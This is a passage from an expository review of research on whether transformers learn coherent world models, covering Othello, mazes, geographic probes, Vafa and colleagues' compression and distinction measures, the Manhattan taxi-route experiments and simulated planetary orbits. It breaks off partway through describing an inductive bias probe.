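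Karvonen's networks also encoded the players' skill, which counts as part of the state because strong and weak players make different moves in the same position. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. This information also affects play. Adding a vector for high skill raised the larger network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves, and subtracting it in normal games reduced the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%.

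### Mazes

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) describes linear probes that reconstructed much of a maze's layout from a transformer's activations at a single token. But attempts to change the transformer's path through the maze by editing its activations along the probes' directions had little success.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports a likely reason. Each input lists the open connections between neighboring cells, separated by semicolons, then gives the start and the target. The network has to write out the path. The researchers studied two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

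They used a sparse autoencoder to find the encoding. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long catalog. In both networks, first-layer attention gathered information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that followed it. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan used two, one shared by all connections and one specific to that connection. An edit along a single probe direction would also have disturbed the shared feature, which may be why the earlier edits failed.

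Spies and colleagues then switched connection features on or off and checked whether the network solved the altered maze. Adding a connection worked better than removing one. In Stan, adding worked in 35% of cases and removing never did. But the failed removals are weak evidence about whether Stan used its features, because each removal test needed an input with an extra connection to remove, and Stan couldn't handle inputs longer than those it had trained on.

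These edits answer the objection for the features that responded to them, though less convincingly than in Othello. Encoding the state is also less impressive here, because the input already lists every connection. The network only has to collect this information and use it to find a path, whereas Othello-GPT has to work out a board that its input never describes.

Linear probes sometimes work better than sparse autoencoders for editing a network's internal state. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compared the two methods on a chess network. Edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, and edits with sparse autoencoders succeeded 41% of the time. An edit may therefore fail because the researchers changed the wrong directions, even if the network uses the state.

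### Places and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text, encodes where places are. They fed in the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They also trained probes to predict the locations of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

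For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates of new places around the world (R² = 0.91). Its R² was 0.86 for new places in the United States but only 0.36 for those in New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that such a probe could succeed even if the model has no map. If the model encodes only which country a place is in, the probe can learn each country's coordinates and assign them to every place there. To test this, they trained probes on places outside one country, then tested them on places in that country. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 50%. The average was 7% when training included the country and 16% when it didn't. The probes tended to put the missing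 countries in the right direction but not the right position. The researchers call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model might instead encode membership in regions that don't follow national borders.

The evidence that Llama-2 uses this information is patchier. In the smallest model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activity tracked release dates. They gave the model the title and creator of a song, a film and a book, each followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activity at different values. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases, which answers the objection for this neuron and this kind of question.

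For places, Gurnee and Tegmark only switched neurons off. When they set one of these "space neurons" to zero, the model became much worse at predicting the word "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". This shows that the neuron matters for some geographical text, but not that the model uses coordinates. A closer parallel to the Othello edits would be to move a city on the encoded map and check whether the model's statements about the city's neighbors, climate and distances changed to match. Gurnee and Tegmark write that they had "barely scratched the surface" of how the model uses these representations.

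Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the spatial representations of two other language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and found that the edits affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that required geographical information. This is evidence that the models use those representations, but the test is less precise than the one with Othello, where the rules determine exactly which moves should follow from each edit.

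## The argument that near-perfect prediction can hide an incoherent model

The edits to Othello-GPT leave open whether the network encodes a board the same way whichever moves led to it, and a high prediction score doesn't settle that either. A model that predicts the next token exactly must have recovered the automaton behind its data, but in 2024 Vafa and colleagues argued that this guarantee doesn't extend to nearly exact prediction. A model can score arbitrarily close to perfect and still contain no information about the automaton's state.

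### Connect-4 with a blind model

Their example is cumulative Connect-4, a variant of Connect-4 in which two players take turns dropping disks into the columns of an upright grid until it is full. Nobody wins, even if someone gets four in a row, so the only rule is that a player can't choose a full column. With 7 columns and n rows, each token is a column number from 1 to 7, a game has 7n tokens, and the state is the number of disks in each column.

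Now take a blind model, which ignores the history and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If no column is full, any move it picks is legal. Each column holds between 0 and n disks, so there are (n + 1)⁷ states, and in n⁷ of them no column is full. The share of states in which the blind model is certain to name a legal move is therefore

(n / (n + 1))⁷

For 1,000 rows this is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, and it gets closer to 100% as the grid gets taller:

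| Rows | States in which every move is legal |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.3% |
| 100 | 93.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.93% |

With 1,000 rows there are about 10²¹ possible boards, and the model does not distinguish between any of them. The table counts every state once, but testing on random games would give similar results, because the columns fill at about the same rate and the first to fill usually does so only near the end of the game.

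### Sequences that tell two states apart

On the five-position line, a test that looks one move ahead can't separate position 2 from position 3, but a test that looks two moves ahead can. These tests rest on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. Two histories belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A finite automaton can tell the legal sequences from the illegal ones if and only if the number of groups is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. The line has six groups, one for each position and one for all the illegal sequences. The groups resemble causal states, but they depend only on which futures are possible, not on how probable they are.

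For any two states of the smallest automaton, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, but the shortest such continuation can be long. On a Connect-4 grid with 1,000 rows, any two boards with at most 500 disks in each column allow the same sequences for the next 500 moves.

Vafa and colleagues define two sets of continuations for a pair of states, q₁ and q₂. Here, L(q) is the set of sequences legal from state q.

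- The Myhill-Nerode interior is L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂), the sequences that are legal from both states.
- The Myhill-Nerode boundary is the set of sequences in L(q₁) but not in L(q₂) that stay in the interior until their last token.

For positions 3 and 2 on the line, "left", "stay" and "right" are all in the interior. "Left, left" is on the boundary because it is legal from 3, but its second move is illegal from 2. "Left, stay, left" and "stay, left, left" are also on the boundary. "Left, left, stay" is legal only from 3 too, but it isn't on the boundary because its first two moves already distinguish the two positions.

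The boundary shows why the Connect-4 example doesn't contradict the result about exact prediction. If a model confuses two states, it makes a wrong next-token prediction at the end of some boundary sequence. A model that predicts exactly makes none of these errors, but nearly all the histories in a test set may end before the point where they would occur. The blind model can exceed any score below 100% if the grid is tall enough.

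### The compression and distinction measures

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare the true boundary with the one implied by the model. Let s₁ and s₂ be histories that end in states q₁ and q₂, and let M(s) be the set of continuations that the model allows after s. The model's boundary has the same definition as the true one, with M(s₁) and M(s₂) in place of L(q₁) and L(q₂). Writing A \ B for the sequences in A that are not in B, and |A| for the number of sequences in A, the two basic quantities are

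boundary recall = |true boundary ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |true boundary|

boundary precision = |model's boundary ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |model's boundary|

Recall is the share of real differences between the states that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences the model draws between them that are real. Neither measure counts the interior, so a model can't raise its score with easy predictions.

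On the line, suppose s₁ is "right, right", which leads to position 3, and s₂ is "right", which leads to position 2. The walker can stay put any number of times, so the true boundary is infinite and a tester has to limit the length of the sequences. With a limit of three moves, the boundary contains "left, left", "left, stay, left" and "stay, left, left".

Suppose a model correctly allows all three sequences after "right, right". After "right", it correctly rejects "left, left" but wrongly allows the other two, because it loses the walker's position whenever the walker stays put. It has reproduced one of the three real differences, so its recall is 1/3. Suppose it also rejects "right, stay" after "right", although this is legal from both positions, and makes no other errors. The model's boundary is then "left, left" and "right, stay". Only "left, left" is a real difference, so its precision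 is 1/2.

The distinction measure averages recall and precision over random pairs of different states. The compression measure uses two histories that lead to the same state, so there are no real differences to find and recall is undefined. Precision is 0 if the model distinguishes between the histories in any way, and the researchers set it to 1 if the model does not.

For example, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2. Suppose a model places the walker at 2 after the first sequence but at 3 after the second. It then allows "left, left" only after the second, so it scores 0 for this pair. A next-token test at these two points would not reveal the error.

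The blind Connect-4 model has perfect compression, but its distinction recall is 0 for every pair of boards.

The compression measure is also stricter than it may look. Listing every continuation a transformer allows isn't feasible, so for the taxi routes the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one history in each pair and checked whether the model also allowed them after the other. A single rejection gives the pair a score of 0. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of exposing a disagreement, a pair would pass only 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of the time. A compression score near one half is therefore compatible with a model that treats the two histories alike on 98% of the sampled continuations. But 30 samples can miss a disagreement, so a complete check would give the same score or a lower one.

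### What counts as an allowed continuation

All of these scores depend on the probability threshold above which a token counts as possible. Vafa and colleagues use 1% in their main results, and a continuation counts as possible under a model only if every token in it is above the threshold.

If the threshold is too low, the model seems to allow nearly everything after every history, which raises compression and lowers distinction recall. If it is too high, the test counts unlikely moves as forbidden. On the line, a perfect model gives each move a probability of 1/3 at positions 2, 3 and 4, so with a threshold of 40% it would seem to allow no moves there. Counting the k most probable tokens as allowed doesn't work for any single k, because two moves are legal at the ends of the line and three in the middle.

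The threshold has a large effect on real networks too. For a Manhattan model trained on random walks, compression is 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1%, 0.79 with 0.01% and 0.99 with 0.0001%, but distinction recall falls to 0.11 at the lowest threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model they trained on taxi routes is incoherent whatever the threshold. This seems right, since no threshold gives perfect scores on all the measures. But how incoherent a model appears depends on the threshold. The random-walk model looks considerably better with a threshold of 0.01%, where its distinction recall is 0.97, than with 1%.

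Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the threshold ad hoc and propose a test without one. They ask only whether the model's most probable next move is legal after every valid history, a property they call soundness, and they search for counterexamples. In their strongest test, a program plays chess against the model and always chooses the legal move that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. One illegal reply proves that a model isn't sound, and none of their 24 models was sound. Soundness is a weaker requirement than recovery, so the test can refute a world model but can't confirm one. On the five-position line, for example, a program that always predicts "stay" is sound.

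### How little a predictor loses without the state

The gap between nearly exact and exact prediction is general, although Connect-4 is an artificial case. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that if the process generating a sequence has n hidden states, the best predictor that sees only the last ln(n)/ε tokens has an average loss within ε of the minimum. For 1,000 hidden states, a window of 691 tokens is enough to come within 0.01 of the minimum loss per token, however far back the dependencies reach. The even process, which a model can predict almost perfectly from the last 20 tokens, is one instance of this theorem.

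The reason is that when the predictor predicts the next token badly, that token must carry information about the past that the predictor lacked, and the predictor can use this information as long as the token stays in its window. This information totals at most ln(n), so the predictions can't stay bad for long.

The theorem shows that a good short-window predictor exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can train it. The simplest such predictor is a table with an entry for every possible window, and its size grows exponentially with window length. Sharan and colleagues prove, under an assumption from complexity theory, that for some processes no efficient algorithm can predict well from much less data than this table would need. In those cases, a short-window predictor may be impractical to train, but no other efficient method would predict accurately either.

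*Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) gives a more extreme example. It starts with an automaton that accepts some strings of N bits and rejects the others, then defines a new set of legal sequences of N + 1 bits. The first N bits can be anything. The last bit can always be 1, but it can be 0 only if the original automaton accepts the first N bits.

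A predictor that always treats both bits as legal makes at most one mistake per sequence. If N is 999, it is right about which bits are legal at at least 99.9% of positions. To correct the remaining mistake, it would have to work out what the original automaton does. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that no efficient learner can do this for all automata of moderate size, assuming problems such as breaking RSA encryption are hard. The result holds even if the training data list the legal next bits at every step, and it applies to neural networks as well as automata.

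But this is a worst-case result, and in other domains the legal next tokens reveal the whole rule. For example, if the rule only fixes the values of certain bits, a single sequence with the legal next bits marked at each step is enough to identify it.

### Many models with the same score

Training might produce an incoherent model even though a coherent one would also predict well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same score on held-out data. The score then can't select among them, so arbitrary details such as the random initial weights determine which one it returns.

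One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person remains infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

Early data therefore determine only this difference. If β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, the growth rate is 0.2 per day. It is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But with 10-day infections, 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with 2-day infections only 4.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for D.

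They found something similar with real data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of genetic variants from groups of closely correlated ones. All 1,000 did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. Their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and their ranking on the British test data correlated only weakly with their ranking on those people (rank correlation 0.135).

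Underspecification differs from the familiar problem of a misleading clue in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improved predictions on the test data, so the best-scoring predictor had to use them. When a procedure is underspecified, a predictor with the right structure can get a top score, but so can predictors without it. This is the case for world models. Nothing predicts a taxi's legal turns better than the true street map, so training doesn't penalize a model for using the map, but it gives that model very little advantage over others that are almost as accurate.

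Statisticians have long known that different models can predict the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about what happened. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that people who fit models to data therefore can't determine which model generated it.

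Teoh and colleagues trained several transformers on Manhattan taxi routes, using different methods. All of them scored 100% on the next-token test, but they differed in compression and in how well they handled detours. The next-token test therefore can't distinguish these models. Because the training methods differed, the result isn't evidence that chance alone can produce such variation.

### Whether rare sequences matter

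A mistake may not matter if it becomes visible only after a sequence that nobody produces. The compression and distinction measures are open to this objection because they draw states uniformly at random, not according to how often people encounter them. A navigation model could score badly because of intersections that taxis hardly ever visit. Sharan and colleagues accept that average error is the right measure for some purposes, such as financial prediction, and regard the success of short-window predictors as good news there. But they conclude that average error is a poor way to train and evaluate models of natural language, where the point of a story may depend on something many pages back.

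The objection holds for a model that will only ever receive inputs like its test data. But a sequence that is rare in the test data may be common in use. One of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models, trained on 16 million human games, had a legal-move rate of at least 99.75% on its test games. Against an opponent that chose its moves at random, it made an illegal move in 11% of games that began with a familiar opening and 50% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. Against an opponent that searched for ways to cause errors, the figures were about 38% and 86%.

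These figures may overstate the model's trouble with the rules. Many of the chess models became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, so some of the illegal moves could be due to game length. But length alone can't easily explain why the opening made such a difference.

Drivers also leave familiar routes whenever a street is closed. When Vafa and colleagues forced detours on models trained on taxi rides, replacing some of the predicted turns with other legal ones, many of the routes became invalid, even though a valid way to the destination always remained. Rare errors also matter to anyone who wants to learn about the world from a model, for example by extracting a street map from it. A map that is correct only along the usual routes would be little help in finding a new one.

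## The Manhattan navigation experiment

Vafa and colleagues first applied their compression and distinction measures to taxi routes in Manhattan, where the true world model is a street map. Transformers trained only on lists of turns became excellent at planning routes, but the researchers concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

### From taxi rides to lists of turns

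The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a stretch from one intersection to the next in one direction. Each street has one of eight compass labels, such as N or SE. Streets leaving the same intersection have different labels, so a direction identifies at most one street the taxi can take next. The typical intersection has two legal turns.

The trips come from New York taxi records for January to March 2014. About 3.4 million trips remained after the researchers removed duplicates and rides outside Manhattan. The records contain only the pickup and dropoff locations, so the researchers matched these to the nearest intersections and computed a route between them. Each training sequence contains the origin, the destination, the directions and an end token, for example "intersection 214, intersection 3051, N, N, E, SE, end". The model never receives the coordinates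 of an intersection.

Each state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are 4,580² (about 21 million) states, plus one for a finished ride.

The researchers built three training sets, which differ in how they choose the route:

- Shortest paths: the shortest route for each taxi trip.
- Noisy shortest paths: the shortest routes on 50 altered versions of the map, each with random extra length added to the streets to imitate traffic.
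- Random walks: routes that ignore the taxi records. Each starts at a random intersection and takes random streets for up to 100 turns, and the place where it stops becomes the destination.

For each training set, they trained two transformers, one with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and analyzed the one that predicted held-out routes better.

| Training set | Routes | Tokens | Model analyzed |
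|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 12 layers, 89 million parameters |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters |

No pair of origin and destination occurred in both the training and the test routes.

### Planning well and scoring badly

Given a new origin and destination, the models produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time. For the shortest-path model, 97% of the routes were the actual shortest path.

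The models also did well on two established tests of world models. Their most probable next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe of the last layer could usually identify the taxi's current intersection. Their scores on the new measures were much lower, with one exception:

| Model | Next-token test | Position probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
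|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | n/a | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly. But for half of the states tested, it allowed a continuation after one route and rejected the same continuation after another route to the same intersection with the same destination. These disagreements appeared only beyond the next turn. When the comparison covered only the turns allowed immediately after each route, the model scored 100% on compression.

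These figures come from the published conference paper. A preprint version gives higher compression scores (0.19, 0.07 and 0.68), but later work is consistent with the published ones. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a new transformer trained on the shortest-path data scored 0.11 on compression and 0.36 and 0.21 on distinction.

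The kind of route seems to matter more than the quantity of data. The random-walk model did better than the shortest-path model and had far more data. But the noisy-path model did no better than the shortest-path model, even though it was the same size as the random-walk model and trained on more tokens in total (8.4 billion over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model).

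The measures are strict, but a transformer can score well on them. Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 0.99 and 1.00 on distinction, so it treats different sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression.

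### Drawing the map that a model implies

To make the incoherence visible, the researchers tried to draw each model's map. They generated 6,400 routes per model between randomly chosen intersections and gave them to an algorithm that starts with the true intersections and no streets. It follows each route turn by turn:

1. If its map already has a street with the right label at the current intersection, it moves along that street.
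2. If not, but the real Manhattan has such a street, it adds the real one.
3. If the turn is illegal, it invents a street with that label to an intersection at most half a mile away. It picks the intersection from which the most later turns on the route will work.
4. If the intersection already has four outgoing streets and the route needs another, it gives up on the route. It also counts the route as a failure if it ends anywhere but the destination.

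The algorithm gives the model the benefit of the doubt by adding nonexistent streets only when necessary. Even so, the map for the random-walk model has streets labeled northwest that head east, and flyovers that pass above other streets. The algorithm failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. When allowed up to eight streets per intersection and invented streets up to a mile long, it still failed on 1,323.

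Even a model with a perfect map might produce a strange drawing if it occasionally output a wrong turn. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and randomly relabeled a turn in some of them. They matched the share of corrupted routes to each model's share of invalid routes, which was 25% for the shortest-paths model, 35% for the noisy-shortest-paths model and 20% for the random-walk model. The map drawn from the corrupted routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the random-walk model's map, so occasional random errors can't explain that model's map.

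The control does not rule out the possibility that a model has the right map but loses track of the taxi. After a relabeled turn, the rest of the route still fits the true streets, so one short false street is usually enough to repair it. But if a model continued as if the taxi were six blocks farther north, its later turns would be correct for that other location. The algorithm would then draw a false street six blocks long to connect the two places, which would make the model's map look wrong.

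The randomly chosen trips also differed from those in training, which probably made such errors more common. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with 50,000 trips drawn the same way as the training trips, the small share of invalid routes still produced false streets.

### Detours

The detour test measures whether an incoherent world model matters to someone who needs directions. The model receives an origin and a destination and chooses its most probable turn at each step. With a fixed probability, the researchers replace that turn with another legal one, and the model has to continue from there. The replacement is either picked at random or, for an adversarial detour, is the legal turn that the model ranks lowest. The researchers allow a detour only if the taxi can still reach the destination within 100 turns.

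The table shows the share of routes that were valid:

| Model and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths, adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
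| Random walks, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.69 is about what would be expected if the model failed every ride with even one detour. A shortest-path route has about 38 turns on average, so if each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, roughly 0.99³⁸, or 68%, of rides have none. The standard error is 0.05, so the model may have recovered from a few detours, but not from many.

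The researchers replaced 1% of the model's turns and left every street open. In MIT's news release about the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes this as closing 1% of the streets.

The random-walk model handles detours far better. It had no trouble when detours of either type replaced 10% of turns, and it failed about half the time only when the adversary overrode 75% of them. This matches its better scores on compression and distinction. Vafa and colleagues take the match as evidence that their measures capture something useful, but with only three models it is at most weak evidence.

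### Would a perfect predictor pass?

The shortest-path model may score low because of its training data rather than because its map is wrong. Balogh and Jelasity raise the same problem in chess. A network trained on strong games sees neither illegal moves nor terrible ones, so next-token training can't teach it to tell the two apart.

Shortest-path routes have this gap too. There is normally one shortest route from an intersection to a destination, so a perfect predictor of these routes would give almost all the probability to one turn and almost none to the others, whether or not they are legal.

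The walker on the five-position line shows what this does to the distinction measure. Suppose every trip takes the shortest way to position 4 and finishes with an "end" token. Compare position 3 with position 2, and limit the boundary to sequences of at most three tokens. It then contains six sequences that are legal from 3 but not from 2:

- "right, end"
- "stay, right, end"
- "right, stay, end"
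- "left, left"
- "left, stay, left"
- "stay, left, left"

Only "right, end" occurs in the training data. A perfect predictor rejects the other five, so its distinction recall for this pair is 1/6, even if its map of the line is flawless.

Distinction precision also drops. Two taxis at the same intersection may have different destinations, so that the first should turn east and the second north. A perfect predictor allows "east" only for the first taxi, although the turn is legal for both. The measure counts this as a false difference, and the pair scores 0.

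The objection therefore holds for the distinction scores in the shortest-path row, which are weak evidence of a wrong map. The same is true of the championship Othello network's poor distinction score. For noisy shortest paths, the objection also applies to the compression scores. A taxi's earlier turns give clues about which of the 50 traffic patterns produced its route, and that pattern affects its later turns. A perfect predictor of that data could therefore correctly make different predictions after two routes to the same intersection.

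But the shortest-path model has other failures that the objection doesn't account for. A driver who knew the map and insisted on the shortest route would take the same route from a given intersection to a given destination regardless of how the taxi got there, and would score 1 on compression, not the model's 0.10. After a detour, the driver would work out the shortest route from the new location. The driver would also have no reason to make an illegal turn, but the shortest-path model makes one on 28% of randomly chosen trips.

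Predicting the training routes didn't require any of these abilities, because a shortest path never includes a wrong turn. So a model can predict those routes almost perfectly without having a map that it can use anywhere else.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the random-walk model, because random walks take every legal turn sooner or later. Some legal turns are still rare in context. For example, a walk that must end 40 turns away and has only 45 turns left will seldom head in the wrong direction. But this rarity doesn't affect the compression test, which compares two routes of equal length to the same intersection with the same destination, so every later turn has the same probability after either route. A perfect predictor of random walks would score 1 whichever turns it rejected, but the model scored 0.50.

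### A wrong map or a lost taxi

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the internals of the random-walk model that Vafa and colleagues released. The paper argues that the model's map is largely correct, but that the model sometimes fails to track its position on it.

The researchers averaged the model's activations over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic direction for each one. On new rides, they could identify the taxi's location from the closest average at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. Linear probes also correctly predicted where a legal turn would lead for 89% of turns at intersections that were not used to fit the probes.

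To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers edited it. They picked rides in which the taxi was one turn from its destination and replaced the encoded intersection with another that was also one turn away but required a different turn. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the correct turn for the substituted intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it in 8% of cases when they used random intersections instead.

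Beckmann and colleagues looked at why this model fails the compression test. Of 146 pairs of routes, 94 failed, but in all 94 the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct intersection. The model therefore went wrong after the test began, while predicting the continuations.

A further experiment supports this. The researchers kept 60 pairs of 12-turn routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.98 when the destination was 1 to 4 turns away, 0.82 at 21 to 30 turns, and 0.17 at 61 turns or more. A typical continuation at the longest distances has 85 turns, so the model must stay above the 1% threshold on about 2,500 tokens to pass with all 30 continuations.

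Long trips are also unfamiliar to the model. In the training data, the destination is typically 9 turns from the origin, compared with 32 in the trips used to reconstruct the map. Teoh and colleagues limited their test trips to avoid mistaking poor long-range planning for a wrong map. Beckmann and colleagues found that 57% of the rides that went off the map did so after at least 60 turns, while still at least 20 turns from the destination. Such situations made up 5% of the test and only 0.1% of ordinary rides.

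In these situations, the model's signal for the true intersection weakens. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the activations, so their directions overlap, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger than the signal for the true one. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. The control with relabeled turns could not rule out this kind of error.

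Losing track of its location probably doesn't fully explain the model's failures. When the researchers reinforced the correct intersection in the activations after every turn, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with 75% adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%. Nearly a third of the pairs still failed the compression test. The reinforcement may have been too weak or applied in the wrong layer, or the model may have other faults.

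Vafa and colleagues define a world model in terms of a model's output. By that definition, the random-walk model still lacks one, because it allows different continuations from the same state. But the edits make it hard to argue that the model contains nothing like the map of Manhattan, and the reconstructed drawings are poor evidence of what it contains.

The models trained on shortest paths differ internally from the random-walk models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17% in the noisy-path model. These low figures are partly due to their method, since a trained linear probe identified the location in the shortest-path model with 92% accuracy, compared with 54% for the averages. But replacing the encoded intersection produced the right turn in only 27% of cases, up from 4% without the edit, compared with over 80% for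 the random-walk models. The shortest-path model's failures on detours and compression therefore seem to reflect a poor map, not just a preference for short routes.

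## The orbital mechanics experiment

The Manhattan tests examine a trained model's output without changing its weights. For planetary orbits, Vafa and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on new tasks and checked how it extrapolated. Their transformer predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict forces, its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fit them looked nothing like the law of gravity.

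### Ten million solar systems

Every training sequence describes a different simulated solar system. The researchers drew the properties of each system at random:

| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Number of planets | 1 to 10 |
| Mass of the star | 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass |
| Mass of each planet | 0.0000001 to 0.001 times the sun's mass |
| Size of the orbit (half the ellipse's long diameter) | 0.3 to 42 astronomical units |
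| Elongation of the orbit | a distribution based on known planets of other stars |

An astronomical unit (AU) is the average distance between the Earth and the sun. The planets' masses run from slightly less than Mercury's to slightly more than Jupiter's, so our solar system fits within these ranges.

The researchers ignored the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the star's. Each planet therefore follows an exact ellipse, and Kepler's equation gives its position at any time. A network that could only fit ellipses could still predict these data.

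Each sequence starts with a token for the time between observations, which is one week in half of the sequences and six months in the other half. The positions of all the planets at the first moment come next, then their positions at the second moment, and so on, up to 1,000 positions. Each position takes two tokens, one for the x coordinate and one for the y coordinate. Ten million such sequences make 20 billion tokens.

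To turn coordinates into tokens, the researchers divided the range from −50 to 50 AU into 7,000 bins. Each bin is about 0.014 AU wide, more than five times the distance from the Earth to the moon. They also tried feeding in the coordinates as continuous numbers, but bins worked better.

The bins affect how much knowing the force helps a predictor. In one week, the Earth moves about eight bins, and the sun's gravity bends its path away from a straight line by about one bin. Neptune moves only one or two bins a week, and gravity bends its path by about a thousandth of a bin. For a planet that far out, continuing in a straight line almost always gives the right next token. With six months between observations, the Earth is on the other side of the sun each time, so knowing the force at one observation does little to help predict the next position unless the predictor also works out the path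 in between. In both cases, there are easier ways to find the next token than calculating a force.

### How well the transformer predicts orbits

The transformer has 109 million parameters in 12 layers, and the researchers trained it for 25 passes through the data. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. Planets don't move far between observations, so a high R² is easy to achieve. Judging by the errors below, a program that always repeated a planet's last position would have an R² of about 0.998 for the next step.

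A comparison of errors is more informative. The researchers had the transformer continue 200 new sequences and calculated the mean squared error of its predictions:

| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the orbit's average position | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| Always predict the last known position | 0.00012 | 0.00014 | 0.040 |
| Transformer | 0.000000019 | 0.000000016 | 0.000037 |

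One step ahead, the transformer's squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than that of the better baseline. In the last column it is still about 1,000 times smaller. (The paper's table labels that column 100 steps, but the accompanying text gives 10.)

The errors are too small to be in square AU, since many of the orbits are tens of AU across. They make sense if the researchers first scaled the coordinates to run from −1 to 1. In that case, the transformer's predictions one step ahead are typically off by about 0.007 AU, or half a bin. Most of that error may come from rounding positions to bins. A prediction that just repeated the last position would be off by about 0.5 AU.

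### How the inductive bias probe works

The Newtonian state of a planet and its star moving in a plane consists of six numbers: the two masses, two numbers for relative position, and two for relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the transformer had a bias toward functions of this state.

The experiment's approach starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. The theorem is roughly that no learning method extrapolates better than any other on average over all possible functions. A method can therefore extrapolate well only for the kinds of function it is biased toward. If a network has learned the world model, those should be functions of the state.

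The test, which the researchers call an inductive bias probe, has six steps:

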